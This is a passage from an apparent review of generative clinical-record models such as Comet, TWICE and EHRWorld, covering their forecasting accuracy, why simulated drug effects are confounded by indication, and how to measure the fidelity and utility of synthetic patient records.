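| Outcomes in hyperlipidaemia (high cholesterol or other blood fats) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| New disease within two years | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
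| Visits, length of stay and readmission | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The measure is AUROC, except for visit numbers and length of stay, where it is the average error. In the first five groups, the ordinary disease forecasts, Comet-L won 19 times, tied twice and lost 22 times. That is impressive for a model that had no training on any of these tasks, but weaker than the overall tally suggests.

Readmission is one of the tasks on which Comet most clearly outperformed supervised models. Waxler and colleagues tested it on 10,000 hospital discharges, 10.7% of which were followed by another admission within 30 days. They excluded patients who returned within a day, since many were probably transfers. Comet-L had an AUROC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best supervised model. The smallest Comet scored only 0.706, so this advantage depended on scale.

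Comet-L scored lower than its comparator on every hyperlipidaemia task. It scored 0.809 against 0.855 for predicting a heart attack within a year of a lipid drug order, and 0.925 against 0.938 for chronic heart failure. Waxler and colleagues could not explain this. A shortage of simulated futures is unlikely to be the main reason, because they generated 80 per patient and these were among the tasks where the gains from generating more had levelled off.

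Simulating too few futures may well be part of the reason Comet-L had a lower AUROC than the supervised models for five of the six new diseases. With 60 futures each, more than half of the patients with a 1% risk would get a forecast of zero, and these ties among low-risk patients lower the AUROC. They have much less effect on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends mostly on the patients with the highest forecasts. Precision is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Comet-L had a higher AUPRC than the supervised models for all six diseases. For new heart failure, it scored 0.184 and the best supervised model scored 0.125.

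The 18 wins at telling similar diseases apart call for more caution. Waxler and colleagues chose nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts and nine rheumatic diseases, and selected patients who later received one of these diagnoses. At the start of the visit where the diagnosis first appeared, Comet-L's AUROCs ranged from 0.594 for acute pancreatitis to 0.873 for alcoholic liver disease. The supervised models mostly performed close to chance, but they had been trained to find each disease in a much broader group of patients, not to distinguish it from similar diseases. Comet may also have used tests that doctors had ordered because they already suspected the disease, a possibility that Waxler and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out.

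The supervised models were also at a disadvantage. XGBoost, a decision-tree method and usually the strongest of them, received only counts of each token in the record, which don't distinguish a hospital stay last month from one eight years ago. A conventional model with a few well-chosen measures of timing might narrow the gap on readmission.

ETHOS predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.921, and Delphi-2M averaged 0.69 on a later period of the British data. These figures do not show that ETHOS is the better model, because death during a hospital stay is far easier to predict than, for example, a first diagnosis of arthritis years away. The ETHOS forecast only has to reach the end of the current stay, while Delphi-2M forecasts much further ahead and covers many more diseases.

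Predicting records from a later period is harder than predicting those of randomly chosen patients from the same period, because medical practice changes. Waxler and colleagues split their patients at random, so Comet's training and test records came from the same years. The Tokyo team trained its model on records up to 2022 and tested it on 7,907 patients admitted in 2023. Each day at noon, for up to 30 days of a stay, the model generated 256 futures and forecast eight events, including death, discharge and blood transfusion. The predicted number of events was close to the actual number for all eight, although the model slightly overestimated abnormal test results. The team did not compare the model with supervised models. It also reserved the hospital's newest patients for testing, so many of them probably had short records.

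### Errors that build up

During training, the model always predicts the next event from a real history, but in a simulation the history also includes events the model has generated. Simulated futures should include rare events at their real rate, so if 2% of similar patients have a stroke, 2% of the futures should include one. But if the model generates cancer diagnoses slightly too often, the extra diagnoses will lead it to generate scans, chemotherapy and hospital admissions, each of which makes further illness more likely in the simulation.

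Small error rates add up over a long simulation. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a simulated future off course, 18% of futures would go wrong within 200 tokens and 86% within 2,000. This is only a rough guide, because some errors matter more than others and a simulation may recover from a minor one.

Simulated time can also drift from real time. Comet counts each gap of three to six months as about 129 days, but if real gaps were spread evenly over that range, they would average 137 days. After eight such gaps, the simulated date would be about two months behind, and a three-year forecast would include events from the fourth year. The Tokyo simulator instead draws a random time from within each range, which avoids this bias.

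Comet's results offer some indirect evidence of drift. Waxler and colleagues forecast 14 outcomes over both one and three years. Comet-L's performance relative to the best supervised model, which makes its prediction in one step, was worse over three years than over one for 13 of the 14 outcomes. On average, its AUROC went from 0.007 above the supervised model's to 0.007 below. Comet-S fell further, from 0.025 below to 0.053 below. We would expect this pattern if errors accumulate and a weaker model makes more of them.

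Other explanations are possible. Simulated futures are more likely to run out of tokens over three years, and Waxler and colleagues discarded the ones that did. The three-year tests also had fewer patients. To measure drift properly, researchers could check whether the gap in event rates between simulated and real patients widens from year to year.

Drift does not seem to be a problem over a single week. The Tokyo team checked how often the real number of events fell within the range of the simulated futures, and this was closest to the expected rate at seven days, the longest period tested. The team expects longer outpatient simulations to be harder.

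Shmatko and colleagues trained a copy of Delphi-2M only on synthetic records of whole lives. Its AUROC on real patients was about 0.03 below the original's, and the drop would have been larger if errors had badly distorted the links between diseases in those records. But AUROC would not show that a disease had become twice as common in the synthetic records, and an average over many diseases can hide large errors in the rare ones.

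### Histories that do not fit

A simulated future has to share the context window with the patient's history. If Comet reserves 2,000 of its 8,192 tokens for the simulation, about 6,200 remain for the history. A 7,000-token record, which would otherwise fit, would lose roughly its oldest 800 tokens.

More of a patient's real history can drop out during the simulation. Whenever the Tokyo simulator fills its window of 2,048 entries, it moves the window forward by 128 entries to make room, so generated events can gradually replace that history.

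Sicker patients tend to have longer records, so they lose the most history when records are cut to fit the model's window. If a heart attack from 12 years ago is cut, the patient may look like someone who never had one, and the forecast may be too low. The model may also generate a "first" diagnosis of a disease the patient has had for years. Waxler and colleagues expect a longer window to improve Comet. Scoring patients with shortened histories separately would show how much worse their forecasts are, because the average can be good even when forecasts for a small group are poor.

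### Repeated diagnoses

Once a doctor has diagnosed a chronic disease such as diabetes, its code may appear again at almost every visit. Suppose a test set contains 100 diabetes codes, of which 95 are repeats and five are first diagnoses. A model that copies old diagnoses into the next visit will correctly predict 95% of the codes, but it will miss every patient who is about to develop diabetes.

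Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, using records from 1.29 million patients of NYU Langone Health in New York. Their model predicts everything that will be recorded at the next visit. They introduced the on-time rate, which is the share of patients flagged no later than their first recorded diagnosis, among those who develop the disease and whom the model flags at some point. A model that only repeats known diagnoses would have an on-time rate near zero, even if its other scores were good.

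To encourage the model to predict new diseases, Rajamohan and colleagues gave a code less weight in training the more often it had already appeared in the patient's record. The on-time rate for dementia and pancreatic cancer rose significantly, while overall precision and recall fell. A developer who looked only at precision and recall would have rejected the change and kept the model that was worse at early warning. The researchers settled on a medium setting for the reduction in weight.

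They then tested the model on first diagnoses only. They excluded patients who already had the disease and those who developed it within a year, since a diagnosis that close may already be visible in the tests that doctors order. The comparison was with BERT, another type of transformer, trained specifically for each task:

| First diagnosis | AUROC, Rajamohan and colleagues' model | AUROC, BERT | AUPRC, Rajamohan and colleagues' model | AUPRC, BERT |
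|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia within 2 years | 0.814 | 0.731 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| Dementia within 5 years | 0.781 | 0.721 | 0.106 | 0.146 |
| Knee osteoarthritis within 2 years | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Knee osteoarthritis within 5 years | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The new model ranked patients better for dementia, but BERT had the higher AUPRC on all four tasks. BERT might be the better choice for a clinic that can follow up only the few patients at highest risk. Rajamohan and colleagues used their model only for one-step predictions, so these results don't measure drift. They consider how best to generate long futures with a model that predicts whole visits an open question.

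The same problem may affect Comet's results. For new diseases, Waxler and colleagues excluded patients who already had the diagnosis. They describe no such exclusion for the outcomes in diabetes, high blood pressure and hyperlipidaemia. Among patients with a lipid drug order, 20% had a chronic heart failure diagnosis within a year. Among those with a diabetes drug order, 60% had a diagnosis of diabetic nerve damage within three years. Such high rates suggest that many of these patients already had the diagnosis. Comet's AUROC of 0.911 for nerve damage is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the condition before it appears.

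Comet does more than copy, though. When filling in the diagnoses for 10,000 office visits, it had an AUPRC of 0.548, compared with 0.098 for reusing the patient's past diagnoses. For laboratory tests during hospital stays, which are more routine, the figures were 0.899 and 0.595. A separate score for events that were new to the patient would show how much of this lead comes from predicting them.

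### Clinical use in late 2026

All the results above come from tests in which researchers gave the models old patient records and checked the forecasts against what had already happened. These tests show whether a forecast would have been right, but not whether doctors would make better decisions with it. Waxler and colleagues list prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the time of the forecast, as future work. The Tokyo team has designed its simulator to connect to a hospital's record system and has shown a prototype.

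Epic is well placed to bring such forecasts to doctors because hospitals already use its software. Some of its features already show clinicians information from Cosmos during care, such as the median length of stay. In August 2026, *Epic Systems wants to use AI to predict future health* (Chaffee, 2026) reported on the company's plans for prediction. The same week, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reported that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with a new Epic tool for outpatient visits. That tool uses AI to draw insights from patients' records, not to simulate their futures, so its launch doesn't show that Comet is in clinical use.

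A hospital would have to check Comet's forecasts on its own patients before using them. Waxler and colleagues published AUROCs by demographic group for five tasks, but did not test whether the predicted risks are equally well calibrated in each group. If the predicted risks were systematically too low in one group and the hospital used the same cut-off for everyone, patients in that group would have to be sicker than others before they got extra care.

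## Asking what a different treatment would do

The forecasts so far assume usual care, meaning the simulated patient gets whatever treatment doctors in the training data tended to give similar patients. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know its effect, such as whether a second diabetes drug would lower the patient's risk of another heart attack. A user can easily pose this question to a model by adding the drug's tokens to the patient's history, generating one set of futures with them and another without, and counting the heart attacks in each.

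The model learned from records in which doctors decided who got the drug, so it learned what happens to the kind of patient who receives it. The difference between the two counts therefore doesn't measure the drug's effect. Waxler and colleagues list questions such as "What if metformin were initiated today?" as future work for Comet.

### A helpful drug that appears to kill

Suppose 2,000 patients come to hospital with an infection, 500 of them severely ill. A drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter, from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 4% to 3% in mild ones. Doctors judge severity at the bedside and give the drug mostly to the severe cases, but nobody enters that judgement as a code.

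| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 3 (3%) | 1,400 | 56 (4%) |
| All | 500 | 123 (24.6%) | 1,500 | 96 (6.4%) |

A model trained on the coded records has only the information in the bottom row. If the user inserts the drug into a new patient's history, 24.6% of the generated futures end in death, compared with 6.4% without it, so the drug appears to almost quadruple the risk of death even though it saves lives.

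This happens because the drug token is evidence of how ill the patient is. The chance that the patient is severely ill is 25% before the model reads the token and 80% after, since 400 of the 500 treated patients were severely ill. Statisticians call this confounding by indication, meaning that the reason for giving the treatment also affects the outcome.

The forecast of 24.6% is correct, because that share of the patients whose doctors prescribe the drug will die. A calibration plot would look perfect. Good forecasts are therefore no evidence that a model can compare treatments.

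### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on a drug means looking at patients who received it. Intervening means giving it to a patient regardless of what a doctor would have chosen, which is often written do(drug). In the example, the two calculations differ only in how they weight the severe and mild cases:

P(death | drug) = 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 3% = 24.6%

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 3% = 9.75%

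The first calculation uses the mix of severity among treated patients, and the second uses the mix among all patients. Withholding the drug from all patients would give 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4%, or 13%. The drug's true effect is the reduction from 13% to 9.75%. A generative model without access to severity cannot make the second calculation.

If severity were in the record, the model could compare severe cases with severe cases, and inserting the drug could give the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, set out the conditions under which this works for a series of treatments:

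- **Exchangeability:** at each decision, the record contains every cause of both the treatment and the outcome.
- **Positivity:** patients with similar histories sometimes got the treatment and sometimes did not, so that there is something to compare.
- **Consistency:** the treatment in the simulation is the same thing as the treatment in the data.

When all three conditions hold, the g-formula gives the effect of a treatment plan. It multiplies the probabilities of each new set of measurements, given the history and the chosen treatments, to get the probability of each possible course. It then averages the outcome over all courses, weighted by those probabilities. A model that generates futures with the treatments fixed approximates this formula by random sampling, if it has also learned the probabilities accurately. Fan and colleagues point out that when exchangeability or positivity fails,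 the same procedure reproduces past patterns of treatment selection.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. For example, a laboratory may report a high potassium because blood cells burst in the sample tube. A doctor who suspects this gives no treatment, and the next test is normal. In the records, high potassium then appears to return to normal without treatment.

Tokenization can worsen confounding even when the record contains the reason for treatment. For example, all blood pressure readings in the lowest decile share a token, although doctors are more likely to treat the patients with the lowest readings. The consistency assumption is also doubtful, because Comet's drug tokens omit the dose, so the same token can represent different treatments.

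### Models that treat care as actions

Several models from 2026 separate treatments from the rest of the record. They are based on the idea of a world model from robotics, which is a model that predicts how a situation will change after a given action.

In *EHRWorld*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 110,513 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV. They divided events into inquiries, such as blood tests, and interventions, such as drugs. At each step the user supplies the orders and the model fills in the test results. An intervention produces no immediate result, but it becomes part of the history and can affect later test results.

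The researchers evaluated EHRWorld on 579 held-out stays. They gave it the real orders from admission to discharge and compared the test results it generated with the real ones. The largest version generated 71.6% of numerical results within 25% of the true value, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model without this training. The same EHRWorld version reached 80.6% when it was given the real history at each step instead of its own earlier output.

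These scores measure prediction under the care that patients actually received. A model could do well by learning which results are typical for patients with certain diagnoses and orders, without learning what any drug does. EHRWorld was also given a list of diagnoses from the discharge summary, which a doctor would not have at admission. Mu and colleagues call their training "causal", but it enforces only the order of events in time. They leave comparing alternative treatments to future work.

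Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, took a different approach. Their model, EHR-WM, is not a transformer and does not write events. It divides a hospital stay into six-hour windows and compresses the patient's condition in each, including 42 vital signs and laboratory values, into a list of 128 numbers, z. The actions, a, record whether the patient received each of five kinds of drug: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, vasopressors (which raise blood pressure), painkillers and sedatives. The next state is

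zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + F(zₜ, aₜ) × (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)

where F is a grid of 128 by 128 numbers that the model computes from the current state and the drugs. The treatment therefore acts by bending the patient's recent course. If the state has not changed since the last window, the final bracket is zero and no drug can have any immediate effect in the simulation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The six-hour averages are another weakness, since a single window can blend blood pressure readings from before and after a drug.

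EHR-WM has only 4.39 million parameters, and its MIMIC-IV training set covers 239,770 patients. To test its response to treatment, the researchers matched treated patients with untreated ones who had similar measurements, demographics and other drugs, then simulated giving the treatment to the untreated patients. The simulated results moved closer to those of the treated patients for all five kinds of drug in both MIMIC-IV and eICU, reducing the distance between the groups by 13% to 44%. In MIMIC-IV, the simulated response to a drug had an average correlation of 0.40 with the real difference between treated and untreated patients for the same drug, and 0.25 with the differences for other drugs.

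The model has clearly learned something specific to each kind of drug, but the test cannot separate a drug's effect from the reasons for giving it. Matching can only account for what is in the record. In the infection example, a model that predicted that 24.6% of patients would die after treatment would match the treated patients exactly and get a perfect score. Removing the drug information lowered the AUROC for admission to intensive care from 0.891 to 0.801, but we would also expect this drop if drugs mainly indicate who is ill. Lee and colleagues say the simulations should not be read as causal effects.

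In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) changed patients' characteristics instead of their treatment. Using a simulator from the University of Tokyo on 195 hospital admissions for COVID-19, they raised the patients' age, C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation) or creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function), then generated possible timelines for the next week. Simulated deaths rose in all three cases. Simulated prescriptions of the antiviral remdesivir rose with CRP and fell with creatinine, in line with advice at the time to use the drug cautiously in patients with poor kidney function.

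Akagi and colleagues call these timelines counterfactual, but they checked them against known associations. The timelines show what tends to happen to patients with a high CRP, not whether lowering it would prevent deaths. The remdesivir result is good evidence that the model has learned doctors' prescribing habits, and those habits distort the simulated outcome when a user inserts the drug.

### Tests with a known answer

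A test of causal effects needs an answer that does not come from the same confounded records, and one way to get it is to simulate patients. In *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Synthea to simulate the same people with and without blood pressure drugs. The true effect was a fall of 20.48 mmHg, and their model, EHRFlow, came within 0.07 to 2.07 mmHg of it on average. This tests a causal effect, but in simulated data where illness did not determine who was treated, and they present it as a proof of concept.

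The most informative test on real patients is in *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026). TWICE is a transformer with 79 million parameters, trained on data from 127,332 intensive care patients at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. It forecasts about as well as the best supervised model, with an average AUROC of 0.836 over 19 tasks, compared with 0.834.

To simulate a treatment, the researchers inserted the order after the delay that was typical in the training data and let usual care continue from there. When comparing drugs, they generated a second set of futures in which the model could not choose any of the drugs under test. They had decided beforehand which way each result should go, and they included drugs that should do nothing or do harm. Some of the average changes were:

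| Situation | Order inserted | Event | Change, in percentage points | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin | Next potassium below 5.5 mmol/L | +1.8 | Up |
| High potassium | Potassium chloride | Next potassium below 5.5 mmol/L | +1.3 | Down |
| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine, a vasopressor | Next mean pressure at least 65 mmHg | −1.4 | Up |
| High potassium | Insulin | Blood sugar below 70 mg/dL | +3.1 | Up |
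| Start of ventilation | Dexmedetomidine, a sedative | Heart rate below 50 | +3.3 | Up |

Lyu and colleagues compared a correct and an opposite treatment in four simulated situations, and the opposite treatment did not make things worse in any of them. Giving potassium to a patient who already had too much of it helped almost as much as the correct treatment. Norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, appeared to make low blood pressure less likely to recover.

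TWICE did much better on the side effects in the last two rows, getting the direction right for all four that the researchers had specified. Doctors rarely prescribe a drug for its side effects, so those are less closely tied to the reason for prescribing. Pantoprazole, a stomach drug that should not affect any of these measurements within hours, changed no result by more than 0.6 points, so evidently not every order makes TWICE predict a sicker patient.

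Some of the odd results could arise because an order can change who gets measured, and the researchers counted only the futures in which someone measured the laboratory value in question. After low blood sugar, 48% of futures included another glucose test within the hour if the user inserted dextrose, compared with 35% if not. But selective measurement cannot explain why lowering a ventilated patient's oxygen supply raised their blood oxygen as much as increasing it did, because 98% of those futures included a measurement.

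A better architecture alone probably won't fix the problem. Lyu and colleagues gave the same histories to a decision-tree model, and its estimates were further off. Norepinephrine appeared to cut the chance of recovery by 14.7 points, and insulin also seemed to do harm. The researchers suggest adding clinicians' notes, which contain some of the reasoning behind each order.

The researchers also simulated two randomised trials. In RECOVERY, dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients, with a rate ratio of 0.64, but the simulated risk ratio was 0.95. In ROSE, a muscle relaxant made no difference to deaths from severe lung failure, and the TWICE simulation also showed no difference. This match is weak evidence, because no order in either simulation, including pantoprazole, changed the predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 percentage points.

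An earlier model, FlatASCEND, had similar trouble. Lyu and colleagues report that 6 of its 10 simulated drug effects went in the expected direction, but coin tosses would get at least six right 38% of the time. They also report that the model failed a test that should have shown no effect.

### Generating hypotheses and choosing treatments

Researchers could reasonably use these simulations to find questions worth studying. They could insert hundreds of drugs into thousands of histories and look for unexpected harms, the kind of effect on which TWICE did best. A proper study could then test the promising leads, though false ones would take up some research time. Simulating an inert drug and an opposite treatment alongside each candidate would expose many of the false leads early.

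*High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, from a team in Tokyo, presents virtual clinical trials and personalised treatment plans as further goals. Virtual patients can mislead even without confounding by indication. *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effect from original RCTs* (2025) reports that adding generated patients to the untreated groups of real trials could double the estimated effect, and in some cases changed its sign. The extra patients also made the estimates look more certain, although they contained no new information about the treatment.

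Using such a simulation to choose a treatment is much harder to defend. A doctor who followed TWICE might withhold norepinephrine from a patient with dangerously low blood pressure, and the model's excellent forecasting scores would not reveal the mistake. Automating the choice would add another danger because, as Fan and colleagues note, a program that searches a learned model for the best plan tends to select plans whose outcomes the model overestimates.

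The simulated effects are also averages over many patients. For a single patient, the standard error of an estimate from 50 simulated futures can be as high as 7 percentage points, several times the 1.8-point effect of insulin, so a comparison of two drugs would be mostly noise.

Lyu and colleagues propose running such models silently in hospitals and recording their forecasts before clinicians act. That would test the forecasts fairly, but doctors would still decide who gets which drug, so the confounding would remain unless some of those decisions were randomized, as in a trial.

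## Measuring whether synthetic records resemble real ones

A synthetic dataset is useful if analyzing it gives about the same answer as analyzing the real records. Developers test this by measuring statistical fidelity, which is how closely the frequencies and patterns in the synthetic data match those in real data. They also measure utility by using the synthetic data for a task, such as training a risk score, and checking the result on real patients.

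*Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven generators with two simple baselines. One baseline, Resample, copies real patients at random. The other draws each diagnosis independently at its rate in the real data. The researchers judged the output mainly against MIMIC-III, an older dataset of 46,520 intensive care patients from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. Because the generators use different coding systems, they reduced every record to a yes/no list of 595 broad diagnoses, with no dates or drugs.

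### Single codes

The simplest check is how often each code appears. If a share rₖ of real patients and a share sₖ of synthetic patients have code k, the absolute error for that code is |sₖ − rₖ|. The average relative error over K codes, in per cent, is

(100/K) × Σₖ |sₖ − rₖ| / rₖ

A generator can have a small absolute error but a large relative error. If a disease affects 0.1% of real patients and no synthetic ones, the absolute error is 0.1 percentage points, but the relative error is 100%. For CorGAN, one of the better generators in the comparison, the largest absolute error for any diagnosis was 4.8 percentage points, while the average relative error was 44%.

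Theodorou and colleagues report an R² above 0.9 between code frequencies in real records and in records generated by HALO, across about 10,000 codes. R² measures how much of the variation in the real frequencies the synthetic ones account for, and 1 is a perfect match. Because R² is calculated from squared errors, common codes affect it far more than rare ones. A code whose frequency is 20% in the real data and 22% in the synthetic data adds 40,000 times as much squared error as a code whose frequency doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%. A generator could get thousands of rare codes badly wrong and still score above 0.9.

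Pang and colleagues found that common codes appeared at close to their real rates in 3.7 million synthetic patients from CEHR-XGPT, but rare codes tended to appear too often. This may be partly because they pooled records generated at several sampling temperatures. The synthetic patients were also younger, with a median age of 53 compared with 59 in the real data.

### Pairs of codes

Single-code checks miss the links between codes. Suppose that 10% of real patients have diabetes and 9% take insulin, all of them diabetic. A generator that draws the two independently matches both rates exactly, but its patients look like this:

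| | Real patients | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and insulin | 9% | 0.9% |
| Diabetes only | 1% | 9.1% |
| Insulin only | 0% | 8.1% |
| Neither | 90% | 81.9% |

Nine out of ten synthetic insulin users do not have diabetes. A check on pairs would find this at once. If pⱼ and pₖ are the shares of patients with each code and pⱼₖ is the share with both, the correlation between the codes is

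aⱼₖ = (pⱼₖ − pⱼpₖ) / √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) pₖ(1 − pₖ))

This is 0.94 for the real patients and zero for the synthetic ones. To get one number for a whole dataset, Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation for every pair and combined the differences:

distance = √( Σⱼₖ (aⱼₖ real − aⱼₖ synthetic)² )

The baseline of independent draws matched the individual frequencies better than any of the seven generators, but its correlation distance was 46.9, compared with 22.2 for CorGAN and 24.0 for PromptEHR, the only transformer in the comparison. PromptEHR still weakened some important links. In the real data, patients with high blood pressure had 3.4 times the odds of diabetes that other patients had, but in PromptEHR's records they had 1.8 times the odds.

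An average over pairs can hide errors too. Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, tested seven generators on a million German cancer registry cases. These are single table rows, not trajectories. Each row contains a full ICD code and, in another column, its three-character category, so the two should always agree. The researchers measured the average absolute error over all pairs of values:

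average pair error = (1/number of pairs) × Σ |p real − p synthetic|

PGM, a statistical model, reproduced the frequencies of single codes almost perfectly, and its average pair error was only 0.2 percentage points. Yet in 93% of its records, the full code did not match the category. The average error stayed low because PGM spread its mistakes over nearly 28,000 of the roughly 60,000 possible pairs, so each one added very little. GReaT, a fine-tuned language model, had the largest average pair error but no mismatched codes. However, it generated only 10,000 records and missed about a quarter of the pairs found in the real data.

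A measure taken over a whole dataset generally gives little information about any one record. If 1,000 of a million synthetic patients are medically impossible, they can change the frequency of any code by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Sequence and timing

Because a patient's visits have an order, Theodorou and colleagues extended their check of code pairs to consecutive visits, comparing about 5 million pairs. Many of the older generators they tested reproduced these pairs poorly, partly because codes recurred less often from visit to visit in the generated records than in real ones.

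For quantities such as the gap between visits, researchers compare the whole distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the two cumulative shares:

D = maxₓ |F real(x) − F synthetic(x)|

where F(x) is the share of gaps no longer than x. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead divides the values into bins. If bin i has a share pᵢ of the real gaps and qᵢ of the synthetic ones, and mᵢ is the average of the two, then

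JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Unlike the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, it also works for codes, which have no natural order.

A reported Jensen–Shannon divergence means little without the bins used to compute it. Suppose half of the real gaps are exactly 7 days and half are exactly 14, but a generator draws evenly from 1 to 14 days, much as HALO draws evenly within a range. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.43. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69 with one bin per day but zero with one bin per week, because half of the gaps fall in each week in both datasets.

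Both measures also leave out which patient each gap belongs to. Shuffling all the gaps among the patients would not change either score, even if a person on weekly chemotherapy then came back after three years.

To test whole sequences, Pang and colleagues counted patients who received continuous treatment. After at least a year of records, a patient had to start a drug for the disease and then receive one at least every 120 days for three years. In the real data, 0.45% of patients qualified for high blood pressure, 0.18% for diabetes and 0.14% for depression. In CEHR-XGPT's synthetic data, the shares were 0.41%, 0.11% and 0.18%. The high blood pressure share is close to the real one, but the diabetes share is almost 40% too low. The researchers credit their extra training on time gaps for the better results, but they report the high blood pressure share without that training as 0.26% in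 one place and 0.36% in another, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Some patterns over time appear only across a population, not in any one patient's record. In *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation*, Josling, Diouf and Khanna (2026) used HALO and a later extension of it to imitate three datasets, including emergency and hospital visits by 3.5 million people in Queensland, Australia. They added a step that turned time gaps back into calendar dates. The records looked realistic, but the daily totals did not rise and fall as the real ones did, and they judged the data unsuitable for time series analysis. The model generates each patient separately, so it has no mechanism for making thousands of patients fall ill in the same flu season.

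### A classifier that looks for differences

Instead of deciding in advance which patterns to compare, a developer can train a classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic records and see whether it can tell them apart. If f is the score it gives a record, with higher scores meaning "more likely synthetic", the result is

AUROC = P( f(synthetic record) > f(real record) )

with ties counted as half. Here a developer wants a score near 0.5.

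Chen and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each code a weight and adds the weights up. With this classifier, independent draws scored 0.494, as if they were indistinguishable from real patients. This is because no set of weights can separate two datasets in which every code has the same frequency, and logistic regression cannot use combinations of codes unless someone adds them as inputs. In the insulin example, it would score 0.5. A classifier that could detect insulin without diabetes would score 0.61 from those two codes alone, and more with hundreds of codes to combine.

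A score near 0.5 is therefore convincing only if the classifier is strong. Chen and colleagues chose a simple classifier so that they could evaluate very different generators in the same way, and they expect a stronger one would change the comparison.

High scores also need interpretation. PromptEHR scored 0.990, so the classifier almost always ranked its records correctly. PromptEHR gave its patients too many diagnoses, and that flaw alone might explain the score. The flaw would ruin a study of how many diseases people have, but it might matter less to a programmer who only needs test data.

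### Training on synthetic records, testing on real ones

The usual test of utility is to train one predictor on synthetic records and another on real ones, then test both on the same real patients:

utility gap = AUROC (trained on synthetic) − AUROC (trained on real)

A gap near zero means that the synthetic data was almost as useful for training as real data. Retraining Delphi-2M on its own output was a test of this kind, and it lowered the score by 0.03. Theodorou and colleagues report 0.938 for HALO's records and 0.943 for real ones, a gap of −0.005. The predictors in that test had to identify chronic diseases from patients' records, which is probably easier than forecasting a disease before it appears.

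Pang and colleagues set four forecasting tasks:

| Outcome | AUROC: real | AUROC: synthetic | AUROC: both | AUPRC: real | AUPRC: synthetic | AUPRC: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days, heart failure | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.645 | 0.351 | 0.320 | 0.345 |
| Hospital admission within 2 years | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.777 | 0.203 | 0.223 | 0.238 |
| Stroke within a year, atrial fibrillation | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.712 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
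| Bypass surgery within a year, coronary artery disease | 0.848 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.333 | 0.265 | 0.326 |

The synthetic data did as well as the real data on two tasks. For bypass surgery, the AUROC fell only slightly but the AUPRC fell by a fifth, so a clinic that acted on the highest predicted risks would notice the difference. Combining real and synthetic data consistently improved the AUROC but lowered the AUPRC for readmission and bypass surgery, although Pang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent.

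The predictors were logistic regressions whose inputs were counts of how often each code appeared. They didn't use the order of events, so the results don't show whether CEHR-XGPT gets the order right.

Some prediction tasks are too easy to show whether synthetic records resemble real ones. Chen and colleagues trained a diabetes predictor on synthetic records in which each diagnosis was drawn independently. It reached an AUROC of 0.995 on real patients, against 0.996 for a predictor trained on real data. The synthetic records had no links between diseases, so the predictor should have learned nothing from them. It probably scored well because the researchers had translated each original diagnosis into every matching code in another system, which made some of the inputs near-copies of the answer. A predictor of high blood pressure trained on the same kind of records did very badly.

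### Copying real patients

The Resample baseline shows what these scores cannot detect. It learns nothing and simply picks real patients at random, with repeats, until it has 50,000. These are some of Chen and colleagues' results on MIMIC-III, with high blood pressure as the outcome for the utility gap:

| Generator | Largest error in any code's frequency, percentage points | Correlation distance | Classifier AUROC | Utility gap | Real patients with an exact copy |
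|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.476 | +0.007 | 71.7% |
| Independent draws | 0.4 | 46.9 | 0.494 | −0.287 | 0.9% |
| CorGAN | 4.8 | 22.2 | 0.720 | −0.078 | 14.4% |
| medGAN | 14.3 | 120.9 | 0.913 | −0.063 | 13.3% |
| PromptEHR | 85.9 | 24.0 | 0.990 | −0.081 | 1.3% |

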